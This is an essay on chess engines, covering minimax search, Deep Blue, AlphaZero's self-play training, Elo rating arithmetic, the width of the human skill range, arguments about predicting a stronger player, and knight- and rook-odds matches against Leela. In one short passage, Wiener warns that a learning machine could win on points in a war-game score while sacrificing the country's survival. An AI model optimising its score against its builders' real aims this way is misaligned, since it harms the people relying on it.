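| Knight takes pawn | Takes a pawn in return: 0 | Retreats: +1 | 0 |
| Bishop to an open diagonal | Partly blocks the diagonal: +0.3 | Plays elsewhere: +0.5 | +0.3 |

The highest score in the table is +3, but the program can reach it only if the opponent makes a mistake. It therefore assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, which makes the three moves worth −6, 0 and +0.3. It then picks the highest and moves the bishop. This procedure is called minimax, because one side minimises the score and the other maximises it. With a deeper tree, the program repeats these two steps level by level until it gets back to the current position.

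The evaluation function in this example contains no rule against losing a queen for a knight. The program avoids the mistake because it looks one move further and counts the pieces. In the same way, a deep search can use the rough evaluation function its builders wrote to find traps and sacrifices they never thought of.

Searching deeper is difficult because the tree grows very quickly. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two plies ahead gives about 1,200 positions, six plies gives 1.8 billion and eight gives more than 2 trillion. Programs avoid much of this work through alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot affect the result. If the program above examines the bishop move first, it has a move worth at least +0.3. Once it finds that the opponent can take the queen, it can drop the queen move without looking at the other reply, because that reply cannot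 raise the move's value above −6.

Deep Blue used this approach to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined 200 million positions per second, which would take a person more than six years at one position per second. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. It won two games, drew three and lost one, winning the match 3.5 to 2.5. Burck reported that the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Deep Blue's win came three decades after that deadline.

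Deep Blue fits Samuel's account of machine skill fairly well. People supplied its chess knowledge, and the rest of its skill came from the speed and accuracy of the hardware, as Samuel had told Fortune to expect of a championship chess program. None of Deep Blue's builders could have beaten Kasparov, but they only needed to describe good positions well enough for a very large search to make up for the errors in the description.

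### Learning without human games

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero does not need people to supply that description. David Silver and colleagues introduced it in a December 2017 preprint and published the full account in *Science* a year later. Its builders gave it the rules of chess, a neural network and a learning procedure, but no human games and no advice about which positions are good. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and AlphaZero's weights started random.

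Samuel had already tried some of the ingredients. His program could play both sides of a game, which he found especially useful early in learning. It also saved positions with the scores its search had given them. Samuel explained that if a three-ply search ended at a saved position, that position's score already reflected three more plies, so the program was in effect looking six plies ahead. He also knew about neural networks, but the ones people could build in 1959 were tiny compared with an animal's brain, and he chose the more efficient course of designing a program for one game.

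AlphaZero learns chess by repeating five steps:

1. The network looks at a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move seems. The other is a value between −1 and 1, which estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.
2. A tree search improves on this first impression. In training, it runs 800 simulations for each move, and each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. The search favours moves that have led to good values so far and moves to which the network gives a high probability, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that value into the record of every move along the line.
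3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one, and continues in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights. They shift so that its move probabilities come closer to the shares of visits in the search, and its value comes closer to the actual result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the process starts again.

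For example, suppose that a position has only two reasonable moves, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. The search finds a problem with the first move. It visits that move 200 times and the second 600 times, so the new target probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The network had also estimated the position's value at 0.1, and the player to move went on to win, so the target value is 1. Leaving out a small term that discourages very large weights, the error that training tries to reduce is

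(z − v)² − Σ π × ln(p)

where z is the result, v the network's value, π the search's share of visits for each move and p the network's probability for it. In the example, this comes to 0.81 + 0.99 = 1.80. If training changed the network's probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75 and its value to 0.6, the error would fall to 0.72.

The process works because the search usually plays better than the network alone. The network learns to find without searching what previously took 800 simulations, and the next search starts from that better judgement. This isn't circular because the network also learns from the results of the games, which the rules of chess determine regardless of the network's evaluations. The process doesn't guarantee sound play in every position, and researchers have found serious flaws in Go programs that learned in a similar way.

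Self-play also gets around a limit that Turing noticed. A pupil taught only through rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of them allows, and the result of a chess game provides very little. AlphaZero made up for this by playing about 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Its search also gave it a further target to learn from at every move.

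This disproves Samuel's rule that the builder must understand more than the machine, at least when it comes to understanding chess. DeepMind's researchers had to understand learning algorithms, and they chose the goal, but they did not have to know why a rook belongs on an open file. A team that had never heard that advice could have used the same procedure.

### The matches against Stockfish

The 2017 preprint reported a match of 100 games against Stockfish 8, in which AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend longer on critical moves, as it was designed to do. Stockfish ran 64 parallel search threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing analysed positions, a combination its developers had hardly tested. It had no library of prepared openings, and the version was a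 year old. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the result was not very meaningful for these reasons. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four specialised Google chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

The paper in *Science* addressed most of this with a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, scoring 574.5 points to 425.5. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine and judging them better.

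Outsiders could not repeat the experiment, because DeepMind never released the program. But volunteers used the published method to build an open program, Leela Chess Zero. In 2019 it beat Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which neither team ran. That is better evidence for the method than another match organised by DeepMind would have been. Hand-written search remained useful, however. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their own fast search in 2020, and according to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, this combination is why current versions would easily beat both Carlsen and Deep Blue.

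### What people learned back

Strong chess players learned a lot from AlphaZero, which suggests that its knowledge did not come from its builders. In their book *Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan described its style, including how it often pushed the rook's pawn up the board towards the enemy king and gave up material for lasting activity.

Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tested whether this kind of knowledge could be deliberately extracted and taught. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts, meaning patterns that distinguished positions where it followed a particular plan from similar positions where it did not. They discarded patterns already common in human games. To check that the rest were teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept,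 and kept the concepts whose examples led it to choose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions.

Four elite grandmasters took part in the human part of the study. Each first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally attempted new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by differing amounts.

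This is encouraging but slight evidence. The study had four participants, a few dozen positions for each and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with the format or from an easier final set. The "correct" answers were AlphaZero's own choices, so the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters would win more games. Still, they were some of the best players alive, and it would be surprising if they had learned nothing from positions chosen because AlphaZero played them in ways people don't.

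### Whether the human still adds anything

A person who cannot beat an engine might still improve its play. Kasparov tried this in June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, when he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both men could consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. He wrote in the *New York Review of Books* in 2010 that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that a shared tool narrows the gap between the people using it.

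In freestyle tournaments, which began in 2005, contestants could use any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with machines mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer. The amateurs knew which engine to trust in each kind of position, and made the engines keep searching lines that the engines would otherwise have dropped too early.

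This story is poor evidence about engines that have had two more decades of development, because it comes from a time when engines had weaknesses that a careful amateur could recognise. It is still a popular argument that people and machines will always be better together.

Correspondence chess is better evidence of how much people can add to engines today. Its international federation allows engines, and players have days to consider each move, so they can run long analyses, compare programs and steer the game towards positions that engines misjudge. Yet nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. This suggests that people now add little, since otherwise the best players should be able to beat opponents who mostly copy their engine's moves.

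This could mean that people no longer have anything useful to add, or that they add a little that never shows in the results, because chess is probably a draw with good play and a strong engine makes very few losing mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would take a long match between a person with an engine and the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time, from starting positions unbalanced enough to produce wins. Without such a match, the most reasonable conclusion is that people now contribute close to nothing during a game at the highest level, although they still choose the openings, buy the hardware and decide whether to play.

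### What the mechanism needs

Chess suits these methods unusually well. Samuel chose checkers because it had a definite goal, exact and known rules, and an intermediate measure of progress, the count of pieces, where more was clearly better. He added that many economically important problems do not have definite, known rules. AlphaZero did not need the intermediate measure, since it could learn from results alone, but it relied even more heavily on the rules. It used them to simulate the consequences of any move perfectly and to determine with certainty who had won.

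AlphaZero also needed a task it could practise quickly and fail at harmlessly. A computer can play a game of chess in seconds, and losing does no damage, so with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero could surpass Stockfish after about four hours of training. If each attempt were a clinical trial or a year of running a company, 44 million attempts would be impossible. A simulation can replace real practice only to the extent that it is accurate, and nobody has a simulation of a company as accurate as a chess program's model of chess.

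The score must also match what the builders want, because a system that learns from a score gets better at whatever the score measures. Wiener considered a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its builders would have to train it on a war game, because enough real wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first. He warned that if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed the country's survival.

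## How large the gap is in chess, and what it lets one predict

In chess, unlike most domains, one can put a number on a gap in skill. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that players use for this. A player's Elo rating goes up and down with results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, then A's expected score is

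E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Games the weaker player needs per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 36.0% | about 3 |
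| 400 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 11 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1,500 | 99.98% | 0.02% | about 5,600 |

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings respond. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses K = 10 for the strongest players. A top player gains 5 points for beating an equal but only about 0.9 for beating someone rated 400 points lower, and loses about 4.1 for drawing with that person. The rating stops drifting once the player's results match the predictions.

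### The toddler comparison in numbers

Stafford puts a beginner's Elo rating at about 1000 and a strong club player's at 1800. Carlsen's peak rating, from 2014, is 2882. Stockfish 17 is commonly rated at about 3640.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | Strong club player | 800 | 1.0% |
| Strong club player | Carlsen | 1,082 | 0.2% |
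| Beginner | Carlsen | 1,882 | 0.002% |
| Carlsen | Stockfish 17 | 758 | 1.3% |

At his peak, Carlsen could have expected to score a little over one point in 100 games against Stockfish 17. A beginner could expect slightly less against a strong club player, and the club player could expect much less against Carlsen. The 758 rating points between Carlsen and the engine are about 40% of the gap between the beginner and Carlsen.

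On this scale, the toddler comparison overstates how far engines stand above the best human. A player has to reach 2500 to become a grandmaster, which is about 1,500 points above a beginner. An engine that far above Carlsen's peak would be rated nearly 4400. A toddler who does not know the rules has no rating. The formula never gives an expected score of exactly zero, so no rating fits a player who loses every game.

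If the ten-year-old in Yudkowsky's metaphor plays like a beginner, the gap to Stockfish 17 is 2,640 rating points, and the formula predicts that the child would score one point in about four million games. But the child represents humanity, and humanity's best player would score about 50,000 times as often.

The gap has since grown because Carlsen's rating fell and Stockfish improved. Carlsen lost 19 points at a tournament in Budapest and began December 2026 at 2804, still the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points for version 18 over version 17 in their own tests, and version 19 added up to 44 more. Adding these gains to 3640 gives 3730. Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would then be about 0.5%, and the gap would be about half the distance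 between a beginner and Carlsen's current rating. This estimate is rough, because an engine's lead over its own previous version may not fully carry over to other opponents.

### How far to trust the numbers

None of this arithmetic comes from games between Carlsen and Stockfish. Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish against other programs, and the formula is reliable only within one pool of players, or between pools with enough games to link them. Ratings from CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, show how much the pool matters. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Fischer random chess, where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, and at 3829 for another shuffled variant. With Carlsen at 2804, the formula predicts that he would score one point in about 1,700 games using the higher rating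 and one in about 370 using the lower. Banks strongly advises readers to consult other lists as well. For standard chess at fast time limits, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May, already above the 3730 in the estimate for version 19.

The zero point is arbitrary too. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, because the formula uses only differences. So it is meaningless to call Stockfish 17 "26% better" than Carlsen on the grounds that 3640 is 26% more than 2882. The 40% figure doesn't have this problem, because it compares one difference with another, but it depends on who counts as a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the human range at 800, which would lower the figure to 36%.

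Draws compress rating gaps at the top of the scale. Schröder (2026), in *Diary STC rating list*, reports that a Stockfish version from January 2026 won 8,937 games against other engines, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. That is a score of 64% over 27,000 games, which corresponds to a lead of only 100 points. Stockfish won 87% of the decisive games, and a player who scored 87% overall would be about 330 points ahead. Nearly 62% of these games were draws, compared with 46% across all 2,782 programs on CCRL's blitz list, though the comparison is loose because the two lists use different conditions. Carlsen's 1.3% could mean roughly one win in 80 games or one draw in 40, but draws are much more likely against an engine that makes so few losing mistakes.

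If chess is a draw with perfect play, there may be a ceiling on ratings. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw, and he puts this level at around 4000. The argument for a ceiling is reasonable, though nobody has proved that chess is a draw. The number is just his estimate, and sixteen engines are already above 4000 on CCRL's Fischer random list, which has its own scale. If a perfect player were rated 4000 on a scale that puts Carlsen's peak at 2882, the gap between them would be 1,118 points, which is smaller than the gap between a new grandmaster and a beginner.

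Hardware and time limits can shift an engine's rating by as much as several years of programming work can. When the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated engines since the 1980s, introduced faster computers in 2008, the average program on its list gained about 120 points, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. CCRL tries to control for this by scaling its time limits to a particular Intel processor. No such adjustment works well for comparing Stockfish, which runs on ordinary processors, with Leela Chess Zero, which relies on graphics chips. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) agreed with another participant that no configuration is fair to both.

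The formula is also hardest to check at large gaps, where players seldom meet and the weaker one scores too rarely to measure. FIDE used to treat any rating difference above 400 points as if it were 400, which let the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gain 0.8 rating points for each win over a much weaker opponent. FIDE changed the rule in 2025, according to Sportal.bg's *Винсент Каймер за първи път влезе в топ 5 на световната ранглиста* (2025), and he then lost 3.4 rating points despite scoring 5.5 out of 6 at a Canadian tournament. With K = 10, he needed a score of about 5.84 to break even, so one draw was enough to lower his rating. Figures such as one point in 5,600 games extend the curve far beyond the gaps tested in play, so they are better read as "practically never".

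### How wide the human range is

Chess programs took about half a century to cross the range of human ratings. They should have crossed it quickly if human players were as close together as in Yudkowsky's picture, which puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence.

Katja Grace, main author of the 2020 AI Impacts study, dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when the first program to play a complete game was rated around 800. She dates the end to 2006, about 49 years later, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list. Kasparov held the human record at the time with 2851, and no human has reached 2902 since. Programs spent almost no time below the beginner's level, because the first one was already about as good as a human novice.

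Grace warns that the early figures are weak. The rating of 800 comes from a chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. She chose the later date because it makes the human range look narrower, which works against her own conclusion.

The end date is also debatable. Many people would choose 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years. Grace points out that the win did not prove Deep Blue was stronger. Its score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, but with only six games, its true strength could have been anywhere from well below Kasparov's to about 300 points above it.

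Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed the human champion. By Grace's figures, they gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006. The best engine in July 2020 was rated 3558, which means a gain of about 47 points a year after 2006. AI Impacts also found a roughly straight line in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress, and faster computers explain part of it.

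These dates reflect how fast researchers and hardware improved, not how long a single system needs to cross the range of human skill. AlphaZero crossed it in hours. A wide human range gives people decades of warning only while researchers are still inventing the methods.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's picture convincing, but Grace's data changed his mind about how well the evidence supported it. He had once used Go as an example of a sudden leap. In 1997, a program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old after starting with an enormous advantage, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on even terms. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. But in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander acknowledged that Go programs too had been improving fairly steadily for years before AlphaGo.

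Alexander was puzzled that great chess players are so much better than poor ones when people's brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals. Grace attributes the gap to harmful mutations. Each generation acquires new ones, and some make brains work less well. A machine with a random broken part performs worse, but an engineer can't infer from this how hard the machine was to design or improve. Similarly, large differences between people may be little guide to how hard it would be to build something smarter than all of them. Alexander thought this left too much unexplained, because the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

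Another possibility is that chess uses the brain very inefficiently. Alexander imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second. A brain can work out where to run to catch a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. If chess is like this, weak players may be using a tiny part of their mental capacity and strong players a larger part, and the range would be wide for chess without being wide for thinking in general. Alexander's counterexample was driving, which relies on seeing and moving. In 2017 self-driving cars had been better than the worst human drivers and worse than the best for some time, so the human range seemed wide there too. (He also considered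 that machines may mix superhuman and subhuman abilities that average out to a human level.)

Or the human range may be enormous. Alexander suggests an imaginary scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's level and continued at the same speed would need 45 more to reach Einstein's. As very rough support, he cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and says that the smallest of those brains differed from a chimpanzee's by about as much as it did from the largest. By his own figures, the gap between the smallest and largest human brains is 450 cubic centimetres and the gap to the chimpanzee's is at least 550, so they are comparable at best. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability, as he admits.

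If he is right about the range, steady progress in AI would take a long time to get from average to brilliant in domains such as scientific planning, as it did in chess. But evolution would also have covered the vast distance from chimpanzee-like ancestors to people in a short time, which would suggest that general intelligence is easy to increase once it exists. We cannot tell from chess which account is right.

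### Predicting the winner without the moves

An Elo prediction uses no information about the moves. Someone who has never seen a chessboard can forecast a result from two ratings as well as a grandmaster using the same formula. Yudkowsky based an argument about intelligence on this oddity in two posts from 2008.

Yudkowsky begins *Belief in Intelligence* with a puzzle. A weak player watches Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", and tries to guess each move. The weak player can only look for the best move, so the guesses are the same for both grandmasters. In what sense, then, does the weak player believe that Kasparov is better? His answer is that the belief is about how the game will end. The weak player assigns more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against the belief.

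His example is a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city, with a friend driving. The passenger cannot guess whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. The prediction would be the same if the friend lived in a different part of the city and had to take a different route. The passenger's model is unusual in predicting only the destination, because a model that predicts where a process ends can usually predict its stages too. For example, if a coin turns over once a minute, the rule that gives its position after 100 minutes also gives its position after 37.

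Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) shows that the passenger or the weak chess player cannot be reaching a confident prediction of the result just by combining vague guesses about the steps. Suppose that Yudkowsky, a poor player, writes down for every position how likely he thinks Kasparov is to choose each legal move. A computer then plays by drawing moves at random with exactly those probabilities. In any position, his forecast of the computer's move is the same as his forecast of Kasparov's. Yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

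Suppose, for example, that a weak player often reaches positions in which the opponent can either play a quiet move, which keeps the game level, or sacrifice the queen. The sacrifice wins in 20% of these positions and loses in the rest, and the weak player cannot tell when it will win. A master can tell and sacrifices only when it wins, while a randomiser sacrifices 20% of the time, whether it wins or not.

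| Opponent | Sacrifices and wins | Sacrifices and loses | Plays the quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Randomiser | 4% | 16% | 80% |

For both opponents, the weak player's best forecast of the next move is an 80% chance of a quiet move and a 20% chance of a sacrifice. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, meaning that moves given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. If ten such positions arise in each game, a sacrifice will decide 89% of games against either opponent. The master wins all of those games, while the randomiser loses four out of five.

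The move forecasts are identical but the results are opposite, so nobody could calculate the results from the forecasts alone. The forecasts include how often the opponent sacrifices, but not whether the sacrifices come at the right moments, which depends on facts about the position that the weak player does not know. A belief in the opponent's skill lets the weak player predict the result without knowing those facts.

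One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that if the original forecasts were well calibrated, the randomising computer would never make a dreadful move that Kasparov would avoid. The example shows that this is wrong, because calibration ensures only that the master and the randomiser sacrifice equally often. The weak player should still expect to lose when the master sacrifices a queen, but to win when the randomiser does.

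*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Stockfish 17 in place of Kasparov. It also explains how this uncertainty is possible in a game whose rules everyone knows. The rules determine what follows from every move, but no player can work out all the consequences, and a stronger player knows more of them. A surprising move from the stronger player is therefore evidence that the weaker player missed something about the position. Turing made a similar point in his reply to Lovelace. The supplement also claims that predicting Stockfish's moves requires being at least as good at chess as Stockfish. This is true of a person working alone, but anyone can predict many of its moves by running a second copy of the engine, which relies on the engine's skill rather than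 their own.

### What the prediction needs

Many processes have unpredictable steps and a predictable result, and most of them involve no intelligence. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* gave the example of a pinball, which bounces unpredictably and still ends in the hole at the bottom. Someone in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, mentioned coin tosses. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 tosses will nearly always give between 450 and 550 heads. In these cases one can calculate the result from the probabilities of the steps, which one cannot do with Kasparov.

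A thermostat is a better counterexample. If someone sets it to 20°C, the room's temperature is easy to predict, but it is hard to predict when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader who proposed it argued that such cases aren't strange, because the result is predictable when a device adjusts its actions to produce that result as circumstances change. This seems right, and it means that a predictable result is not a sign of great intelligence. Kasparov differs from the thermostat mainly in what he can overcome, since Mr. G is trying to beat him and the thermostat has no opponent.

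Yudkowsky says explicitly that the prediction requires knowing the goal. The passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. If Kasparov were letting a child win, someone who relied on his strength would predict the wrong winner, and Samuel's checkers program would have given its pieces away if he had reversed one sign. The supplement to the 2025 book claims that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. That may be true, but one still has to know the destination. In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, so knowing that Stockfish is stronger is enough to predict that its opponent will lose. To predict that people would lose to a superintelligence, one has to argue separately that its goal conflicts with theirs.

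Fixed rules matter because they make the next game resemble the previous ones. A rating summarizes thousands of games played on the same board, with the same pieces and the same definition of winning. When the starting pieces are shuffled, engines have different ratings on a separate list. The airport prediction is less secure because a closed bridge can make the passenger miss the flight even if the driver is excellent.

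The forecast also needs a track record. The reader with the thermostat observed that people know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, and expect him to win because he has beaten ordinary masters before. A rating expresses such a record as a number, which becomes more precise with more games. On CCRL's Fischer random list, the margin of error is 21 points either way for Leela after 463 games and 9 points for Stockfish 18 after 5,897.

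A long record of results helps predict a match only if it shows a large gap between the players. In late 2026 Javokhir Sindarov challenged the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, in a 14-game match with a lead of 72 rating points, which gave him an expected score of 60% per game. If 60% of the games were draws, he would come out ahead in roughly 85% of such matches, so an upset was still quite possible. Viswanathan Anand in 2010 and Ding Liren in 2023 both won title matches against higher-rated opponents, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026), and Carlsen needed a tie-break in 2016 despite a lead of 81 points. By contrast, Carlsen at his peak could have expected to score less than a fifth of a point in 14 games against Stockfish 17.

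No such record exists for a superintelligence, which so far is superior only by definition. Evidence about an actual system has to come from its results in each domain, because even Stockfish's millions of games, which are excellent evidence about its next game of chess, are no evidence about how a machine would do in a negotiation. This evidence is hard to collect in domains where there is no agreed way to tell who won.

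## When greater skill does not win

A rating gap predicts the winner when both sides start with the same pieces and the game leaves the better player room to win. But a weaker player may start with enough extra material to make up for the difference in skill, or may be playing a game so simple that nobody could play it better. Some problems are too unpredictable, or need too much computation, for extra intelligence to help much. A player who nearly always wins may still have a weakness that an opponent can learn to exploit.

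### Starting with fewer pieces

Chess players have long used handicaps, or odds, to make games between unequal players interesting. At knight odds, for example, the stronger player starts without a knight. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9.

The engine Komodo could overcome small handicaps against grandmasters. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave (MVL) lost 4–2 to it in a match with various handicaps, one of which set seven knights against a queen, two rooks and two bishops. Kaufman (2020) recalled in *Komodo vs. GM Lenderman match* that the American grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman had lost 2–1 despite starting with two extra pawns. Hikaru Nakamura also lost to Komodo with the same advantage in November 2020, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*.

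Starting without a knight was too great a handicap for the chess engine Komodo, which lost 5-1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon in April 2020. They played six rapid games, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds per move. *Man vs. Machine* described this as the first formal match on record in which a grandmaster took knight odds at that speed. Doggers reported in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that many experts had expected Smerdon to lose heavily.

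Several programmers, working separately from the main Leela Chess Zero project, later adapted its engine to create bots specifically for odds games. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* gives the results of three of Leela's knight-odds matches, and Kaufman (2025) gives Nakamura's results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

| Date | Human player | Speed | Program | Human's score |
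|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Rapid | Komodo | 5–1 |
| March 2024 | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | Ordinary Leela | 7–3 |
| Late 2024 | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | Leela for odds games | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Classical | Leela for odds games | 4.5–3.5 |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Leela for odds games | 2–14 |

The table doesn't show a clean trend because the players and time limits differ. But Liang, rated 2687, was then the highest-rated player on record to take knight odds from an engine, according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, and he still lost clearly. Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473, won with an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. He won his first two games from closed positions, in which locked pawns leave little room for tactics. Navara prepared for his match by playing through more than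 250 games by hand. Sadler's rules for himself were to keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock.

Ordinary engines play odds games badly because they choose moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. Suppose a program is a rook down and has two possible moves. A solid move gives it a 5% chance of winning. A trap loses to the correct reply but wins 60% of the time if the opponent overlooks that reply. An engine using minimax rates the trap at 0% and plays the solid move. A program that estimates a 30% chance of a human overlooking the reply rates the trap at 18% and sets it.

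The Leela odds bots do something similar, because their developers trained them against models of human play. They choose tricky moves and avoid exchanges, since trailing 8 to 9 in points of material is better than trailing 4 to 5. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots, says avoiding exchanges also helps against other engines.

The best evidence about larger handicaps comes from rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a November 2025 event where 19 strong players faced the bots in classical games, with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. It compares the event with the rook-odds bot's blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50. The performance rating in the table is the rating that fits Leela's results with the handicap included.

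| Opponents at rook odds | Their average rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 grandmasters, blitz | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% | 2909 |
| All players in Jerusalem, classical | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% | 2321 |
| Titled players in Jerusalem, classical | 2150 or higher | 9, 5, 3 | 68% | 2417 |

The Jerusalem players needed great precision to win. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, calculates each player's accuracy from Stockfish's evaluations. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90–92%. The sample is small, and most of the rook-odds players were between 12 and 23 years old, so many were probably better than their ratings. Kaufman estimated that an even match at classical speed would take a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

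Leela's performance was almost 600 points higher at blitz, although it played at blitz speed in both settings and only the humans' thinking time changed. Kaufman estimates that people usually play about 500 points better in classical games than in blitz, so a handicap seems to make thinking time slightly more valuable.

Leela is competitive at blitz even when it gives up its queen for a knight. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 games on those terms. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters, who hold the title just below grandmaster, played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, beat Leela. He won 20–14 after losing the first day. The next best player scored 25–32.

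All these online results warrant some caution. A participant in Kaufman (2026), *Queen for Knight challenge*, complained that blitz proves little because people blunder through oversight at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bot would perform several hundred points lower with long time limits, but said that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which graphs public games by handicap and rating, says the statistics are probably biased in Leela's favour.

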